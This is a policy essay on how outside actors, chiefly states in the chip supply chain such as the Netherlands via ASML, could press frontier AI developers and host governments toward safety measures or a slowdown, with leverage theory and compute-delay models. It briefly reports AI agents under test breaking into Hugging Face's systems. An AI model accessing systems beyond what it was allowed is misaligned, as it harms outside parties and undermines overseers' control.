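# How outside actors can press frontier AI developers and their host governments towards safety and a coordinated slowdown

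## Who could press AI developers, and what would they ask for?

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, almost all in the United States and China, do this work and decide how fast to move and which precautions to take. The governments of the countries where they are based (their host governments) can overrule them. Other states, suppliers, investors, customers, scientists and the companies' own employees control neither the companies nor those governments. But many of these outside actors have something that a developer or its host government wants, and some would like to use it to obtain safer practices or a slower pace. A lever is anything an outside actor can give, withhold or threaten for that purpose.

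### Who leads, and who carries the risk

The American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their best-known Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu (maker of GLM). Other countries are far behind. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so frontier development is probably even more concentrated than these figures suggest.

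The gap in private investment is even wider. Brookings puts private investment in AI in 2025 at nearly 286 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House figure, reported in Fortune, that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Chinese companies get a lot out of the compute they have. Kumari also cites Fortune's reporting that Chinese models handle about three quarters of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at roughly a fifth of the American cost, while American models stay months ahead and do better on the hardest work.

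A developer profits from a more capable model, but a failure can harm people who had no part in building it. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic has disclosed break-ins of its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, names two larger dangers: that humans lose control of AI systems, and that one person or company gains too much power through them. Both would also affect people outside the United States.

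Outsiders who depend on US models can also lose access to them through a US government decision. In June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Hospitals, banks and ministries abroad that had built on those models could do nothing about it.

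### Two routes

An outside actor can press a developer directly. A hospital group can refuse to buy a model without an independent test report, an insurer can raise the developer's premium, or an engineer can resign. A few executives can then decide within days how to respond. The usual objection to direct pressure is that a company that gives in alone will lose ground to less careful competitors, which will carry on creating the same risk.

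The other option is to press the host government, which can bind every developer on its territory at once. It can do so abruptly, as the June directive showed. But a government has many interests besides safety, and outsiders have to compete with them. In the United States, voters are the outsiders with the most obvious influence on the government. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too quickly and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Democrats then won the November midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. Investors exert the opposite pressure. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, its sharpest one-day drop since April 2025, amid worry about tighter rules, as Vesti.bg's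 *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* reports.

A rough map of the levers looks like this.

| Outside actor | What it can give or withhold | Whom it presses | What the target can do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Chipmaking machines, materials, memory, finished chips | Developers, through their chip supply; host governments | Withhold processors, cloud services or military protection |
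| European Union and other large markets | Permission to sell | Developers | Withdraw products; ask Washington for tariffs |
| Investors, lenders, insurers | Capital and cover | Developers | Find other backers |
| Power companies, local authorities | Electricity, land, permits | Developers | Build elsewhere |
| Business and government customers | Revenue | Developers | Sell to someone else |
| Staff and scientists | Skill, inside knowledge, credibility | Developers first, governments through publicity | Replace or ignore them |
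| Other states, international bodies | Recognition, votes, neutral ground for talks | Host governments | Stay away |
| American voters | Votes | Washington | Promise and delay |
| Washington | Advanced chips, rented computing power | Chinese developers and Beijing | Build domestic chips |
| Beijing | Critical minerals, a market for American goods | Washington and American firms | Tariffs, tighter chip controls |

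The last two rows are included because each host government is an outsider to the other's companies. Most of the remaining levers apply to American firms. Chinese developers rely much less on foreign capital, insurers and staff, and this imbalance is a problem for anyone who wants both countries to slow down together.

### What makes a lever work

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how trade gives one country power over another. Hirschman had studied Nazi Germany's dealings with its smaller neighbours. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied under two per cent of Germany's imports. Either country could stop the trade, but doing so would have ruined Bulgaria and only inconvenienced Germany. The stronger side's power comes from this asymmetric dependence, which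 grows with how much the weaker side gains from the trade and how hard it would find it to replace its partner.

Leverage over AI tends to weaken as the target finds replacements for what could be withheld. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese firms may buy under American licence, yet they have ordered few of them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought the country was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right on both points, withholding H200s would still hurt China today, but would hurt it less every year.

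The United States and its allies depend on each other for AI. The American industry cannot do without the lithography systems, wafers and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor) that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply. Those allies need American processors, models and cloud services. For example, Noetra, Japan's flagship project for AI in robotics, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

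In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that the shape of a network can give some states power over others. Global networks of payment, data and supply tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains from connecting where others already connect. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

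The tightest chokepoint in AI is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the most advanced chips and which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Washington has some legal control over these machines too, because the US Commerce Department's foreign direct product rules are the basis on which it claims authority over some chip equipment that foreign firms make with American technology. In November 2026 Washington also issued a rule that brings data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil under American licensing, to stop Chinese customers from using American-designed chips offshore.

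Even strong pressure can fail because of what the sender asks for. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which means persuading someone not to start something, from compellence, his word for making someone change course. In deterrence, the sender draws a line and waits. The target complies by doing nothing, and can claim it never meant to cross the line. Compellence needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The target also has to change course publicly, which is humiliating, and must believe that the pressure will stop once it does, or it gains nothing by complying. Asking a government never to connect AI to the launch of nuclear weapons is deterrence, while asking companies to slow a race in which they have already sunk hundreds of billions of dollars is compellence and much harder.

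These ideas yield four questions to put to any proposed lever.

1. Does it hurt or help the target enough?
2. Is the threat or the offer credible?
3. Can the target do what the sender asks, and prove that it has?
4. Can the sender bear the cost and the retaliation?

A little algebra shows how they hang together. Let *L* be the target's loss if the sender carries out its threat, and *C* the cost of complying. Let *p* be the chance, as the target sees it, that the sender acts if the target refuses, and *q* the chance that the sender acts even if the target complies. Refusal then costs *pL* on average and compliance costs *C* + *qL*, so a target that weighs only these costs gives way when

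$$(p - q)\,L > C.$$

Suppose a developer would lose 10 billion dollars from a supply cut, and puts the chance of one at 60 per cent if it refuses a demand (*p*) and 10 per cent if it complies (*q*). It will accept any demand that costs it less than 5 billion dollars. If nobody can check whether it has complied, the sender is as likely to cut supplies in one case as in the other, so *p* equals *q* and the threat gives the developer no reason to comply, however large the loss. Being able to verify compliance therefore matters as much as being able to inflict a loss. The sender's own costs can lower *p*, because a target will not expect the sender to carry out a threat if it knows that doing so would ruin the sender. The same rule applies to offers, with a gain in place of the loss and the chances of receiving it in place of the chances of punishment.

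The June directive is an example of the problem the third question is meant to identify. Washington made a narrow demand, Anthropic could not meet it in that form, and the result was a general shutdown that the directive had not called for.

On the fourth question, Brookings makes the strongest case against using leverage at all. Washington could respond to a middle-power coalition (a group of states with real economic weight but no leading frontier developer) by attaching conditions to processor licences, tightening cloud contracts, applying pressure through security ties or imposing tariffs on semiconductors. The State Department has already drafted a letter to partners, reported by Reuters in August 2026, stating that membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, rules out "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings concludes that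 Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies as leverage, since this would provoke the confrontation they need to avoid. That seems right for states whose aim is reliable access to AI. It is less persuasive to a government that believes unchecked development could end in catastrophe, because a trade war would then be the smaller loss. Much of the disagreement over outside pressure stems from different estimates of how likely that catastrophe is.

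### From disclosure to a pause

Many outside actors would not ask for a slowdown. Brookings, for example, wants middle powers to bargain for choice and continuity of supply, which means asking for more AI on better terms. The possible demands for safety run roughly from mild to severe.

**Disclosure** is the easiest request for a developer to meet. The developer publishes what its models can do, which tests it ran and what went wrong. This causes some embarrassment and perhaps reveals some commercial secrets, but it does not by itself stop the developer from doing anything.

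**Outside testing** gives independent evaluators access to the model and to the developer's safeguards. Its value depends on who chooses the evaluator and what happens after a bad result. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory audits and for restrictions on developing or deploying models that fail safety requirements.

**Security standards** protect a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learnt, from theft and keep the model from accessing systems without authorisation. This demand appeals to host governments because it also keeps the technology from their rivals.

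**Limits on automated AI research** would restrict the use of AI systems to design and train their successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. This is the first demand on the scale that would directly limit the pace of AI development. Compliance would be hard to check because the research runs in a company's own data centres, on the same machines that serve its customers.

**A slowdown** is a deliberate cut in the pace of frontier development, short of a halt. The parties would have to agree on what to measure, such as the growth of computing power in training runs or the interval between model generations. Amodei thinks a broad international limit on the rate of progress would be far harder to agree on than a ban on particular dangerous uses, because the gain from cheating could be enormous.

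**A pause** temporarily stops specified kinds of AI development. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A pause would burden the target more than any other demand, but it may be easier to verify than a slowdown. An inspector could in principle use chip counts and power use to check whether a developer had kept to a ban on training runs above a set size, whereas the parties could argue endlessly over whether it had gone "a third slower".

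### Where Washington and Beijing stand

In mid-September 2026, when several heads of American AI companies called for a slower pace, Trump replied that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official name for AI in general. The same day, he said that working with Chinese leader Xi Jinping on AI governance would hurt American companies.

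The accord fills one page. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and whether they stay within bounds, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the government appoints no common auditor and the text prescribes no single method of testing. None of the four layers addresses the speed of AI development. On the scale above, the accord reaches outside testing and some security, but it is voluntary and each company hires its own auditor.

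The accord now at least has dates. The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the schedule that the White House announced. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are to be in place, and the companies "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors will provide the first real evidence of whether the accord changes anything, if the companies let them publish.

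Trump's language on AI regulation softened in November but kept shifting. Shortly after the midterms he told CBS that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). China has in fact had binding rules on generative AI services since 2023. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed anything that would "stifle" the technology. VOA quotes him as rejecting "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters to outsiders, because he would be objecting to international rules in the first version and to strong rules from any source in the second. After meeting Xi that day, he told Fox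 News that "we both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

This may mean that the president is open to persuasion, or that he tells each audience what it wants to hear. No binding federal rule has followed so far. His administration is also divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". These divisions give outside actors an opening, because some members of a divided government would welcome outside support.

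Chinese officials have spoken more favourably of joint rules than of slowing down. When the American executives made their September appeal, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In October China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control and should discuss rules for the whole world, Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington also spoke of human control after the November summit. None of these statements commits China to a particular limit, and almost any system that people can switch off could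 be said to be under "human control".

The most specific Chinese remarks come from advisers who do not speak for the government. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reports them secondhand, through the Russian agency TASS and the South China Morning Post. In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that development comes first and that mere worries do not justify restricting it. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not held back innovation. Gao made one exception, for systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits their designers set. An outside actor who asked Beijing to limit such systems would at least be asking for something a Chinese state adviser has publicly said he could accept.

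## Could countries in the chip supply chain slow frontier AI?

The supply chain for AI chips in American data centres includes factories in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. At several steps, one to three companies supply nearly the whole world. The governments of the places where those companies are based could stop the supply or attach conditions to it. How much that would slow AI, and how soon, depends on which step they choose.

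### From design to data centre

American companies dominate AI chip design. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's processors provided over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's own chips provided much of the rest. These companies outsource manufacturing to foundries, which are factories that make chips to order.

That foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. It took about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, but a designer who switches foundry has to rework the chip for a different process, which can take a year or more.

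TSMC prints circuits with lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, has around 80 per cent of the overall lithography market, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race*. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, which give off light of a very short wavelength. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors, and only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors smooth enough. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) points out that the light source is developed and built by an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer. Germany and the United States could therefore each stop the production of EUV machines without Dutch consent.

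Japan is a major supplier of chipmaking materials and equipment. Its companies make about 90% of the light-sensitive coating (photoresist) needed for EUV printing, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it. Shin-Etsu and Sumco together produce about half of the world's silicon wafers.

The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea and the American firm Micron makes mostly in Asia. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix at 62 per cent of shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron at 21 per cent and Samsung at 17 per cent, though Samsung has since regained ground. TSMC joins the memory and processor on a single base, a step called advanced packaging, and most of its capacity for this is in Taiwan. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the finished part into racks for data centres.

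### How soon a cut-off would take effect

| What stops | Who could stop it | When the supply of AI chips would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | Netherlands, Germany, United States | After one to two years |
| Service and parts for installed machines | Mainly the Netherlands | Gradually, over about a year |
| Photoresist | Japan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within weeks or months |
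| Finished processors | Taiwan | Within weeks |

A chipmaker needs many months to install a new EUV machine and bring it up to full output, and an advanced wafer then spends about three months in the plant, though these timings are rough. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, TSMC would keep making as many chips as before but lose the ability to expand. It could still raise its output of AI processors for a while by making fewer phone chips. A ban on deliveries would nevertheless hurt more now than when demand is weak, because ASML's management expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML Aktie*, a German stock-market report.

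Servicing is a stronger lever because it affects machines that chipmakers already own. A ban on servicing would leave ASML's customers in China without maintenance, software updates or spare parts, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields, the share of usable chips on each wafer, would degrade within 12 to 18 months on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older and simpler type. EUV machines would probably deteriorate faster, because technicians must regularly replace the mirror nearest the light source as tin debris fouls it. ASML may also be able to stop some machines without waiting for them to deteriorate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, as a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

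Photoresist spoils within months, so chipmakers cannot stockpile years of it. Memory and finished processors are closest to AI developers in the supply chain, so developers would notice a stoppage as soon as stocks ran out.

### New chips and installed chips

None of these measures would switch off chips already in data centres. Developers would keep those chips and keep finding ways to get more out of them. A simple model shows how much this matters.

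Researchers often measure progress in "effective compute", which is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If hardware grows by a factor *H* each year and efficiency by a factor *A*, effective compute grows by *H* × *A*, and the time *t* in years that a tenfold gain takes is

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln (H A)}.$$

If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain takes 1.1 years. If chip production stopped completely worldwide, hardware would stop growing (*H* = 1), effective compute would grow threefold a year, and the same gain would take 2.1 years. Progress would therefore continue at about half its previous speed.

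Hardware has lately grown faster than that. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The threefold figure for efficiency comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months, equivalent to efficiency growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The data end in 2023 and the pace may have risen since, so a sixfold rate is worth trying as well.

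| Hardware growth before the cut-off | Efficiency growth | Tenfold gain with new chips | Tenfold gain without new chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 14 months | 25 months | 11 months |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 3.3-fold | 6-fold | 9 months | 15 months | 6 months |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold, falling to 1.7-fold after the cut-off | 12 months | 50 months | 38 months |
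| 3.3-fold | 6-fold, falling to 2.4-fold after the cut-off | 9 months | 31 months | 22 months |

The first three rows assume that efficiency research carries on as before. This is doubtful, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. The last two rows assume that efficiency would improve at half its former rate (in logarithms) once hardware stopped growing, which makes the delay roughly three times as long. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) offers some support for this assumption. It found that most of the efficiency gains it could account for came from changes whose benefit grows with compute, above all the move to the transformer design. If so, freezing the hardware would also freeze part of the benefit of better algorithms. Nobody knows how large that part is, and it affects the result more than the exact growth rate of hardware does.

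In the model, installed chips also never fail, and developers keep dividing them between training and customers in the same proportions. If a tenth of the stock failed each year, the 25 months would become 28. A developer that doubled the share of its chips used for training would win back nearly eight months, but only once.

A ban on new EUV machines would do less than a total stop, because existing plants would keep adding to the stock of computing power. When that stock grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 per cent of the computing power in use at the end of a year was added during that year. If chipmakers could only repeat that output each year, the stock would grow to 1.7 times its present size after one year, 2.4 times after two and 3.1 times after three, compared with 36 times after three years if the old trend continued. If efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would grow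 tenfold in about 17 months, compared with 12 months under business as usual and 25 under a total stop. Better chip designs would shorten this further, since each new generation of processors gets more computing out of a wafer.

So countries in the chip supply chain could delay frontier AI by somewhere between a few months and a few years. The delay would be worthwhile if people used it to make AI safer or to agree on something that lasts longer.

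### Attaching conditions to ASML's service

Some people who work on AI safety would rather put conditions on the chip supply than stop it. They propose that ASML service a chip plant only if the plant lets only safe developers use its chips. TSMC would have to write this condition into its contract with Nvidia, Nvidia into its contracts with cloud companies, and the cloud companies into their contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. If a developer refused independent testing, for example, nobody would be allowed to sell or rent it new chips.

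The scheme is attractive because it would not need a treaty and developers could not escape it by moving. Every country with an advanced chip plant needs ASML, including those with laxer rules than Europe's, so the usual complaint that strict European rules will drive AI companies abroad would not apply.

A fairly weak threat could also work if the demand is modest. Suppose independent testing would cost a developer 50 million dollars and losing its chip supply would cost it 10 billion. By the inequality in the previous section, the developer should give in if refusal raises its risk of a cut-off by more than half a percentage point. A demand to slow down might cost the developer as much as the cut-off itself, so it would work only if refusal made a cut-off nearly certain.

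Checking compliance would be hard. ASML can see how its machines are running, and TSMC knows which company ordered a wafer, but neither knows who will rent the finished processor two years later. Somebody would have to certify developers, trace chips through resellers and cloud companies, and decide what happens when one customer among hundreds breaks the rule. Withdrawing service from an entire TSMC plant over one developer's misconduct would also harm carmakers, hospitals and phone companies. Such a disproportionate threat is hard to believe, which is a reason to restrict individual chip sales instead and keep the servicing ban for a foundry that refuses to take part at all.

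It is also unclear who would give the order. The EU is known for cautious regulation, but its member states control export licensing. Schenk (2026) observes in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* that the Dutch government faces retaliation alone because it alone decides on ASML's exports. He wants to pool that power at EU level so that member states share the retaliation. This would make a threat more credible once the EU had agreed on it, though 27 governments would presumably take longer to agree.

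Blackman reports in *ASML's warning for Europe* (The Parliament Magazine) that ASML is wary of becoming a geopolitical tool, and that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that no region controls enough of the supply chain to direct outcomes through chip allocation alone. Fouquet has an obvious interest in saying so. ASML could also threaten to expand abroad, a worry that led the Dutch government to promise 2.5 billion euros for the Eindhoven region in 2024.

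### The case for using ASML against Washington

Europeans discussed using ASML as leverage several times in 2026, nearly always for purposes other than AI safety. In January, when President Trump threatened tariffs to obtain Greenland, analysts at the bank Macquarie suggested that the EU could tax exports that Americans would struggle to replace, such as chipmaking equipment. *7 ways Europe could hurt the U.S. economically* (Edwards, 2026) includes this option and quotes Joachim Klement of the investment bank Panmure Liberum, who expected Trump to escalate at first but back down within a couple of weeks if Europe stayed firm.

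The June directive that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models gave countries in the chip supply chain a second motive, to secure their own access to frontier AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues, 2026) argues that leverage at a chokepoint is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful when AI advances fast and the best models pull far ahead of cheap ones. Washington would then have strong reasons to ration access, and a country that supplies something essential could insist on a share. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* likewise urges Europe to become indispensable rather than self-sufficient.

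A government that wanted slower and safer AI could also use this reasoning. Its case would be stronger in one respect, because it would not mind losing access to American models it thinks are dangerous, whereas a country that wants those models harms itself by cutting off the chips they run on. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls controls on ASML's exports an "appealing desperation move" for countries that AI has left behind, even if the controls go against their economic interest.

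But if The Hague used the same threat over ASML to resist tariffs this year and to secure access to models next year, an American developer would have little reason to believe that passing a safety test would protect its supply. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the Dutch could shift the balance of leverage "overnight" by making their controls on exports to China conditional. That might well sway Washington. But if the Dutch carried out the threat and loosened those controls, Chinese companies would get better chips and American developers would feel more pressure to hurry, so both would speed up.

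*Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on middle powers, notes that nobody has tested empirically how far these countries can use their positions in the chip supply chain. For evidence, it turns to the American-Dutch talks of 2022 to 2024, in which Washington pressed for limits on sales by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. Casteels adds that the Netherlands has only ever restrained ASML under American pressure. *The Limits of Leverage* concludes that hosting the company has arguably led to the Dutch being pushed around more.

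### What Washington could do in return

American law reaches ASML's machines partly through a rule on foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece, the first EUV machine bound for China fell below that share, so the US government could not forbid the sale and had to persuade the Dutch prime minister instead. Innovation Origins reported that the US government has since cut the threshold to zero for some of ASML's machines.

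The foreign direct product rule goes further because it does not depend on the share of American parts. When the Commerce Department extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Congress is now considering removing such exemptions. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), a bipartisan bill, would ban the sale and servicing of most DUV machines in China. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls under the Senate version and 240 under the House version. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to any machine containing American technology, including nearly all of ASML's machines.

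These powers let Washington forbid ASML to sell, which is no threat to a government that wants ASML to stop supplying TSMC. The debate tends to overlook this limit. Washington could withhold the San Diego light source, but ASML would then be unable to build EUV machines for anyone, and American developers would lose the chips that Washington was trying to protect. An American threat to block ASML's sales to China is much more believable. Losing those sales would cost the company up to nine billion dollars a year, by IO+'s October estimate, without reducing the supply of processors to American data centres.

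Heavy use of the rule also carries a long-term risk for the United States. The Centre for European Reform (2024) reported that Washington had hesitated to control European chip firms unilaterally because it feared they would remove American technology from their products. Doing so for EUV machines would take many years, since the American part produces the light.

The US government might also try to keep ASML's machines running without Dutch consent. The company has thousands of employees in the United States, and an administration that treated AI as a matter of national security could order them to keep servicing American plants. Those plants would still eventually run out of German-made mirrors for the machines. The fictional scenario Europe 2031 ends with the United States issuing an ultimatum for control of ASML as Europe drifts towards China. It illustrates why a small state may hesitate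 to advertise its control over something a superpower needs.

The strongest American means of retaliation lie outside the chip industry. *The Limits of Leverage* mentions finance, cloud computing and American military protection, and judges the Netherlands "outgunned" once all of these are counted. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from a policy institute at Bocconi University, favours using ASML as leverage but also claims that Washington has brought support for Ukraine into the bargaining. Taiwan and South Korea are even more exposed. Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter China, and about 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea. Both governments are therefore unlikely to cut off processors or memory to the United States over AI safety, even though their cut-offs would work fastest.

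Refusing to supply every company outside China that makes chips for frontier developers could also put as much as 35 billion euros of ASML's annual sales at risk, about four times what it stands to lose from the MATCH Act. ASML expects sales of 44 to 45 billion euros in 2026, with about 20 per cent from China, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. Nearly all the rest comes from the United States and other parts of Asia, and Casteels puts Europe's share in 2025 at under one per cent. A Dutch member of parliament has already called the potential loss from the MATCH Act "disastrous" for the economy.

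The Dutch response to the MATCH Act is the best current evidence of how useful this leverage is. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "we will not simply be told what to do" and that he and the EU would consider whether countermeasures were needed. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that allies must agree on controls, not impose them, as Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports. A French minister promised that the EU would "have a response" if companies such as ASML suffered, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. But nobody has publicly threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers. If the Dutch government will not make that threat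 to protect a fifth of the sales of ASML, its most valuable company, it seems unlikely to make it for AI safety, unless its view of the danger changes a great deal.

### Pax Silica

Most of the states that could cut off supplies have joined Pax Silica, whose purpose is to keep those supplies flowing. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands signed in June, and its trade minister said membership would strengthen the country's trading position (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026). Taiwan has endorsed the declaration without signing it.

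The declaration does not appear to bind anyone as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, so a member could still impose conditions on its exports. But doing so would be politically harder than before. About 35 countries have signed a separate statement that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind the group, has also spoken against a restrictive approach to AI, as Combs (2026) reports in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

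On 15 November ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). It calls for "coordinated efforts to address economic coercion" and supply-chain disruptions, and the US government would surely describe a safety embargo as both. Japan and South Korea signed but the Netherlands did not, so the Dutch government is a little freer to join an embargo. But the signatories also plan five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI, where Japan and South Korea could push for higher security standards for developers without threatening anyone.

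### A cut-off would slow Americans most

TSMC makes the processors that American developers depend on, including Nvidia's and most of Google's and Amazon's. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips where they can get them, but their domestic supply would continue if TSMC stopped. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces Huawei's Ascend AI processors on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that it already owns. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese plants. Only about 40 per cent of the chips made this way are usable, against the usual 80, and one analyst believes that Chinese firms cannot shrink their circuits any further with these tools.

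The United States would start with a large lead. Suppose it has 74 per cent of the world's compute, the White House figure in the previous section, and China has 15 per cent. If American growth stopped and China doubled its stock every year, China would catch up in about two years and four months. Chinese production may well be too slow for that. But an American president who merely found it plausible that China could catch up might treat the cut-off as help for Beijing, and American developers would have a strong argument for using their remaining compute to move faster at the expense of safety.

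A government that wanted to slow both the United States and China would also have to withdraw ASML's service from Chinese plants, which the MATCH Act demands. The Dutch could therefore offer to accept tighter limits on servicing in China in return for an American commitment on safety, such as binding outside tests for frontier developers. Because Washington would get something it wants, the Dutch would not have to threaten an ally. Nothing suggests that Jetten intends to propose such a bargain, and his government's stated aim is to keep the bill from passing.

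The bargain might also slow China less than expected. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's market for chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, Hindustan Times reports. A lithography specialist quoted in the same article expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese competitor could hire its local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them. China could also retaliate against the Netherlands by restricting supplies of raw materials. And ASML would lose some of the Chinese revenue that helps fund its research, which would reduce the technological lead that makes its machines worth withholding.

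## Have supply cut-offs and sanctions moved powerful states before?

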